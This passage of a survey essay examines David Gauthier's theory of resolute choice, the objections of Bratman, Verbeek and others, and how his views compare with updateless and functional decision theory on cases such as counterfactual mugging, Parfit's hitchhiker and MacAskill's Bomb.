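Uzan-Milofsky doubts that the threshold does what Gauthier wants. If Michelle would give in every time, perhaps she now cares more about cake than about being slim, and the test only detects that she has changed her mind. Uzan-Milofsky also argues that sophistication is the better method whenever a goal matters, because people make resolutions where they are weak and so are likely to fail. But whether sophistication is better depends on how likely failure is. If Irene relies on resolve and has a probability *q*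 of giving in, her expected value when she plans is 5(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 5 − 4*q*. This is more than the 4 she gets from a wired jaw as long as *q* is below 1/4.

Finkelstein, whom Uzan-Milofsky also cites, thinks that no one can carry out a resolute plan against temptation, because people always choose what they most prefer at the time. On her view, a plan is infeasible if it needs resolve, and following it is just ordinary choice if it doesn't. Gauthier would deny that people always choose what they most prefer. In his 1996 essay "Commitment and Choice", he criticised McClennen for conceding too much to orthodox theory by requiring each act to maximise the preferences the agent has when she performs it. On Gauthier's account, Irene can stick to her diet while still preferring to abandon it, whereas on McClennen's she comes to prefer sticking to it.

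Uzan-Milofsky adds that Gauthier disagreed with McClennen's rejection of separability. But she describes a right to reconsider a plan at each step, which is weaker than separability. When you reconsider whether to help your neighbour, you take into account that she has already helped you because of your assurance. If you followed separability strictly, you would ignore this and leave for Florida.

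Nothing in her account suggests that Gauthier dropped the 1994 test in the 1997 paper, and the test she reports from his later "Rethinking the Toxin Puzzle" (1998) is much the same. The threshold seems to be an addition for cases where preferences change. In the harvest case and the toxin puzzle, preferences stay the same, so the agent only has to compare outcomes.

### Bratman on temptation and the toxin

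Michael Bratman agrees that people should often stick to their plans. As *The Normative Power of Resolutions* summarises his view, people who were unable to follow through on their intentions could not pursue projects that take time. People also often lack the time, information or clarity of mind to think a matter through when they have to act. But Bratman denies that any of this makes it rational to drink Kavka's toxin.

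Bratman distinguishes temptation from the toxin case in "Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention" (1998). In his example, Ann prefers an evening with one beer and a good book to an evening with more beer and no book. At dinner, after her first beer, she briefly prefers a second. He thinks she should consider how she will see her decision at the end of the evening. She will be glad if she stuck to one beer and will regret it if she didn't, so she has reason to keep to her plan. By contrast, someone who has won Kavka's million and leaves the toxin alone will have the money and her health the morning after, and nothing to regret.

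According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier replies that an agent decides what to intend and what to do in a single deliberation. When she decides to intend to drink, she decides to drink, and in the morning she can only reconsider that decision. If things have turned out as she expected, and she is still better off than she would have been without the plan, she has no grounds for changing it. Bratman could accept that the decision to intend and the decision to drink must match, and conclude that a rational person cannot form the intention.

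Bratman compares how the agent will feel if she keeps to the plan with how she will feel if she abandons it, while Gauthier compares keeping to the plan with never having had it. On either comparison, Ann does better by sticking to one beer, but only Gauthier's comparison favours drinking the toxin.

In the harvest story, once you are in Florida, you will not regret having left your neighbour to harvest alone, so Bratman's test gives you no reason to return her help. If she can foresee this, she won't help you. Bratman could add that breaking a promise is wrong, but Gauthier designed the example to find out what reason a person has apart from morality. Bratman's account is suited to explaining why people should resist temptation, but it does not explain how purely self-interested people could trust one another.

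### Verbeek on success

Gauthier and McClennen both defend their ways of choosing by showing that people who use them do better. Verbeek calls this "pragmatic foundationalism" and argues that success is not enough to make a way of choosing rational. He begins with the philosopher David Velleman's objection that selecting a method of choice by its results is itself a choice, which also requires a method. Using the method under examination would beg the question. Verbeek thinks a pragmatist can resist this objection by denying that there is any truth about the correct method beyond the benefits of adopting it.

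Verbeek then turns to Gauthier's contrast between belief and action. Gauthier says that a person may recognise that an irrational belief would make her life go better, but if she recognises this of an act, she can't also suppose it rational to reject the act. Verbeek replies that this is the wrong comparison, because action aims at a good life while belief aims at truth. A person who recognised that a belief was true could not suppose it rational to reject it either. He concludes that in both cases a rational method aims at success but doesn't guarantee it, and an irrational method can succeed.

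This shows that a rational method may fail on a particular occasion, which Gauthier can accept, but not that a method people reliably expect to serve them better could be irrational. Verbeek himself holds that a justified belief in success is necessary for a theory of rational planning. That is close to what Gauthier needs, but he still lacks an argument that such a belief is also sufficient.

Verbeek also argues that when preferences shift, it may be unclear what would count as success. Suppose someone must choose among three lotteries whose prizes depend on which of three events occurs. Her regret is the gap between what she wins and the most she could have won in that event, and she wants to keep her largest possible regret small.

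| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Largest regret, all three available | Largest regret, only A and C available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 | – |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |

She plans to take A, but once she has passed up B, she prefers C. Verbeek thinks she should resolutely take A, because someone who cares about regret should still take into account B, which she could have had. A person tempted to try an addictive drug just once has the same pattern of preferences, but Verbeek thinks he should be sophisticated and stay away from the drug. Verbeek thinks Mark should be myopic and let his preferences change. To tell which method is rational, one has to know what lies behind the preferences.

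McClennen can partly answer this by saying that he recommends resolve only where the earlier and later selves agree on what is best. Gauthier's distinction between proximate and vanishing-point preferences also separates Mark from Irene. It helps less with the regret-hater, whose preferences change with the options rather than as a reward approaches. The argument doesn't apply to the harvest or the toxin puzzle, where the agent ranks the outcomes the same way throughout.

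Hurley reports that Gauthier, in his last essays, stopped relying on benefit alone and treated it as one source of reasons among several. On this view, someone moved only by her own advantage can't be a true friend, and similarly a true cooperator must treat her promise as a reason to act. The farmer who promised to return help therefore still has a reason to do so after receiving it. The view gives less support to drinking the toxin, since the person who intends to drink it has made no promise.

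## Updateless and functional decision theory: who cites Gauthier, and where the theories agree

Updateless decision theory (UDT) came out of discussions on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, fifteen years after "Assure and Threaten". Its developers wanted to know how a machine should choose, especially when someone else can predict its choice. Their answer, to act on the plan that was best beforehand, is close to what Gauthier said in the 1980s. Functional decision theory (FDT) followed in 2017. Several writers have linked these theories to Gauthier, but they cite different works of his, and his works are inconsistent with one another.

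### The two theories

In Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent is a program that takes all its memories and observations as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs the agent at certain points. The agent works out how the world-program would run for each output it could return, and picks the output with the highest expected utility. It doesn't first discard the possibilities that its observations contradict.

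Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had posted on LessWrong that March. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over $100 had the coin landed heads. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks for the $100. Paying now gets you nothing, but Dai's agent pays. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, if Omega predicts perfectly, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing.

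In February 2010, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai revised the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy at once. Suppose you see a coin and must then choose between $10 and $20, but you get nothing if you would have chosen differently on seeing the other side. An agent that settles each case separately might take the $10 because it expects to take the $10 in the other case too. An agent that chooses both answers together takes the $20. The revised rule is to find the policy π with the highest value of

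EU(π) = Σ P(*w* | π) × U(*w*)

and then do what π prescribes for the observation you have actually made. The sum runs over possible worlds *w*, U is utility, and P gives the prior probability of each world if you follow π.

FDT puts more weight on how predictions work. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare an agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Given the same sum, the calculators show the same answer, although neither affects the other. A good predictor's model of you is related to your decision in the same way. According to FDT, you should therefore ask which output of your decision function would have the best results, including its results through other people's predictions of it. The paper compares single acts, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer to compare policies. In that form, FDT agrees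 with UDT about all the cases below.

### Citations and influence

The philosopher Richard Chappell connected Gauthier with Eliezer Yudkowsky on LessWrong in 2010, when he wrote of an "Eliezer-Gauthier methodology" and raised Parfit's objection to it. Sylvester Kollin, who also writes on these theories, cites Gauthier's 1997 paper on resolute choice.

The most direct credit to Gauthier comes from Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They divide UDT into two ideas: choosing policies instead of acts, and treating identical algorithms as bound to give identical outputs. They write that the first idea "follows in the wake of Gauthier (1994)", and they credit the second to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

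"Assure and Threaten" is an odd work to cite for this. Gauthier discusses policies there, but he lets an agent abandon one that has left her worse off than she would have been without it. Soares and Fallenstein's example shows the difference. A blackmailer can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays him $100 million, and he releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. They conclude that the agent should refuse even after he has released the virus. Suppose the agent had resolved to refuse, but the blackmailer wrongly expected it to pay. Under the 1994 test, keeping the resolution gives a *K* of −$150 million. Without the resolution the agent would have paid, so *N* is −$100 million, and it should pay. Gauthier could recommend refusal only as part of a wider policy of resisting threats, and only if that policy's benefits on other occasions made up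 for the loss. The prior-judgement rule, which he had just abandoned, fits the example much better.

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz says that FDT closely resembles both *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory". He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's manuscript for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and one of his complaints was that it mentioned neither work. The version that Yudkowsky and Soares posted in 2017 cites Gauthier's 1994 article, not *Morals by Agreement*, in a list of works with ideas "reminiscent of FDT".

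These citations show a resemblance, but they are weak evidence of influence. In his post, Dai says that he was combining ideas from the forum with a few of his own, and he doesn't mention Gauthier. Rice traces Dai's thinking back to mailing-list messages from 1999 and 2006. Rice's timeline mentions Gauthier only in a quotation from Soares and Fallenstein, among material that Rice had yet to add. Yudkowsky and Soares say that James Joyce's work on causal decision theory influenced FDT, but they don't say that Gauthier's work did. "In the wake of" may mean only that Gauthier came first. Gauthier could have had an indirect influence through Parfit, since one of the standard cases for UDT comes from *Reasons and Persons*, where Parfit also published his threat-ignorer example.

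### The argument from success

Gauthier and the defenders of FDT argue in much the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though you had. Their reason is that agents who behave this way get more of what they want. They add that it would be strange to have to hide decision theory textbooks from people you love in case the correct theory made them worse off. Gauthier similarly complained that, on Parfit's account, rational deliberation defeats the agent's own aim.

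Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent who could rewrite her own decision procedure would stop being a straightforward maximiser before facing certain problems, if she had started as one. Gauthier had likewise started from the fact that a straightforward maximiser would choose a different disposition for herself. Researchers still study when an agent would keep its own decision procedure, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines this question for several versions of UDT.

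Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, puts Gauthier, McClennen and FDT in one family and explains their dispute with orthodox theory as a disagreement about what to vary in an experiment. In Newcomb's problem, if you hold the contents of the boxes fixed and vary the act, people who take both boxes end up $1,000 richer than people who take one. If you vary the decision theory people follow and let the Predictor respond, those whose theory tells them to take one box usually get a million dollars. Both results are correct, but Greene thinks the second experiment is the right test of rationality, because it would be odd if being rational limited the success of a person who already has accurate beliefs and unlimited powers of calculation.

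An orthodox theorist may reply that the Predictor rewards irrational people. Greene answers that the Predictor rewards a predicted choice, whatever reasoning leads to it. *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) gives the example of a straightforward maximiser who would feel terrible about cheating someone who had rescued him. This maximiser would pay his rescuer for orthodox reasons and do as well as anyone else.

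Schwarz accepts that purely selfish people might do better over their lives by following FDT, but he doesn't think this makes its advice correct. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you will never face such a choice again. According to FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz objects that you are already being blackmailed, so it is too late to avoid it. Parfit made the same objection to Gauthier, using an example in which the payment is a coconut.

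A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that a perfect predictor would never have blackmailed someone who was going to refuse, so the situation is impossible. The commenter added that if the predictor is fallible, the situation is possible but rare, and FDT still does better on average. Schwarz answered that he had meant a fallible predictor and that he didn't consider average success the right test. The commenter's first point has some force against cases with perfect predictors, but the second repeats the ex ante standard that Schwarz rejects.

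### Three test cases

Parfit's hitchhiker is the harvest story with higher stakes. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you will give her $1,000 when you arrive. She can't make you pay, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares value your life at $1,000,000. If she errs equally often in both directions, your expected cost is $10,990 if you are someone who will pay (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000) and $990,000 if you aren't (0.99 × $1,000,000). You should pay under FDT, and also under the 1994 test, since *K* is −$1,000 and *N* is −$1,000,000.

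The theories disagree about counterfactual mugging. Suppose you heard about the game beforehand and resolved to pay. Under the prior-judgement rule, you hand over the $100 when the coin lands heads, because the resolution was rational and you had allowed for losing. Under the 1994 test, *K* is −$100 and *N* is $0, so you refuse. You could foresee this, so you couldn't have sincerely resolved to pay, and you forgo a gamble worth $4,950. The risky harvest assurance failed for the same reason.

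Repeating the game doesn't help if you know how many tosses there will be. Suppose you adopt a policy of paying, have won nothing so far, and lose the last toss. The policy has brought you no benefit, so you refuse. Omega can predict this, which makes the last toss worthless to anyone who hasn't already won. So if you lose the second-to-last toss, still having won nothing, you have no future gains to offset the $100, and you refuse then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier toss, back to the first. This is an especially severe form of Mintoff's objection to Gauthier's appeal to policies.

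The philosopher William MacAskill devised Bomb as an objection to FDT. In it, you must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but you can see that it holds a bomb, which will burn you to death if you take that box. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right-hand box. If she had predicted that you would take the left-hand box, she would have left it empty. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and you are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect anyone else.

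A policy of taking the left-hand box even if you see a bomb has, judged beforehand, a one in 10²⁴ chance of killing you. A policy of taking the right-hand box almost certainly costs $100. The left-hand policy is better unless you count your death as worse than losing $10²⁶. Under FDT, you should therefore take the left-hand box even while you are looking at the bomb.

The table assumes that you knew about each case in advance and committed to the policy that was best beforehand. A dagger marks a verdict worked out here from Gauthier's rules.

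| Case | Prior-judgement rule | 1994 test | UDT and FDT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, after the rescue | Pay | Pay† | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging, after losing the toss | Pay† | Refuse† | Pay |
| Bomb, on seeing the bomb | Take the left-hand box† | Take the right-hand box† | Take the left-hand box |

The prior-judgement rule agrees with UDT in every row. Gauthier could hardly have objected to the rule's verdict in Bomb, since he had already accepted that Parfit's islander should keep the coconut and die. The 1994 test agrees with UDT only about the hitchhiker. Greene notes in a footnote that Gauthier's later theory succeeds with assurances but not with threats.

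### Actual and hypothetical commitments

The table assumes that you made a commitment, which makes the prior-judgement rule look closer to UDT than it is. Suppose the hitchhiker faints before the driver arrives. The driver studies his face, predicts that he would pay, and takes him to the city, where he wakes up and learns what happened. He has made no promise or resolution, so neither the prior-judgement rule nor the 1994 test gives him a reason to pay. UDT does, because a policy of paying was best whether or not he had ever thought about it.

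Gauthier's earlier talk of dispositions comes closer to UDT here, since a person can have a disposition without having decided on it. Greene restates the idea in terms of plans: if at some earlier time it was best to follow a plan that includes an act, you should now perform the act. It is hard to say which earlier time counts. Greene imagines a psychologist who gives you a billion dollars if she predicts that you will accept a later offer of $1,000. A second psychologist then gives you a million dollars if he predicts that you will refuse the offer. Before both predictions the best plan is to accept, between them it is to refuse, and after both it is to accept again.

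McClennen's theory uses the time when you made your resolution, so it doesn't help someone who first hears of Newcomb's problem when the boxes are already in front of him. In a footnote, though, McClennen left room for resolutions one would have made. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" theory (2010) uses the plan you would have chosen with your initial beliefs, before you had any evidence, and so comes very close to UDT. But Greene finds a problem with it if plans matter only through what they cause. Suppose the driver makes her prediction on 1 July 2013. Without any evidence, you don't know whether that date has passed, and a plan to pay can affect her prediction only if it hasn't. If you think the chance that the date is still in the future is less than about 0.001, the plan's expected benefit doesn't cover the $1,000. Greene's solution is to judge plans from the beginning of the agent's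 life, or of everything. In his 2018 paper he suggests that FDT might avoid the problem, because it relies on logical dependence and doesn't need a starting date.

Someone who prefers actual commitments could instead make one very general commitment today, to do from now on whatever she would have wanted to commit herself to. With the prior-judgement rule, this would give her most of UDT's verdicts. She would have to say that making the commitment was rational, but not that taking the box with the bomb is, which is close to Parfit's view of useful dispositions. With the 1994 test she would gain much less, because she would have to drop the general commitment whenever it had left her worse off and she couldn't expect to recover the loss.

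### What the agent may learn

Once Gauthier's 1994 agent knows that she has lost the toss, the $10,000 she might have won is part of neither *K* nor *N*. In UDT it still counts, because the agent ranks policies using her prior beliefs and uses her observation only to find the action that the best policy prescribes.

The prior-judgement rule lies between these positions because it relies on what you knew when you committed yourself, which may already be a great deal. If you first hear of the mugging after the coin has landed heads, you have no good reason to commit to paying, so the rule never applies. UDT instead uses the beliefs you held before you learned anything about the coin.

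A perfect UDT agent doesn't need Gauthier's exception for unforeseen circumstances, because her policy already covers every possible observation. Real people's plans leave out most possibilities, so people need an exception like this, but Dai's statement of the theory includes no rule for when to use it.

### Intentions and predictions

In Gauthier's examples, an intention or disposition causes benefits in the ordinary way, because other people detect it. In FDT, the benefit requires only a prediction that depends on the same decision function as the act. The agent doesn't have to announce anything, or even exist when the prediction is made.

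Soares and Fallenstein show the difference with a second blackmail case. The blackmailer copied the agent's original program before the agent could change itself, and he bases his prediction on the copy. A resolution made now has no causal effect on the copy, so an agent that counts only causal effects sees no point in resolving to refuse. UDT treats the agent and the copy as running the same algorithm, so if the agent resolves to refuse, the copy does too, and the blackmailer doesn't make the threat. Gauthier's arguments about sincerity don't apply to this case, because the blackmailer never observes the agent's present intentions.

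This wider dependence can lead to strange results. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT ruled out having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Under FDT, he should therefore have children. On Gauthier's view, this gives him no reason to have children, since he has made no commitment and his disposition had no effect on his father.

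FDT also requires the agent to suppose that a fixed mathematical function gives an output that it doesn't give. Schwarz points out that mathematicians who suppose something impossible are willing to derive any contradiction from it, in which case every option would have every result. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the main drawback of their theory is the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions. They reply that people already reason fairly well about unproved mathematical claims and about how others will predict them. Gauthier doesn't need to suppose anything impossible, because a person could sincerely have intended something else.
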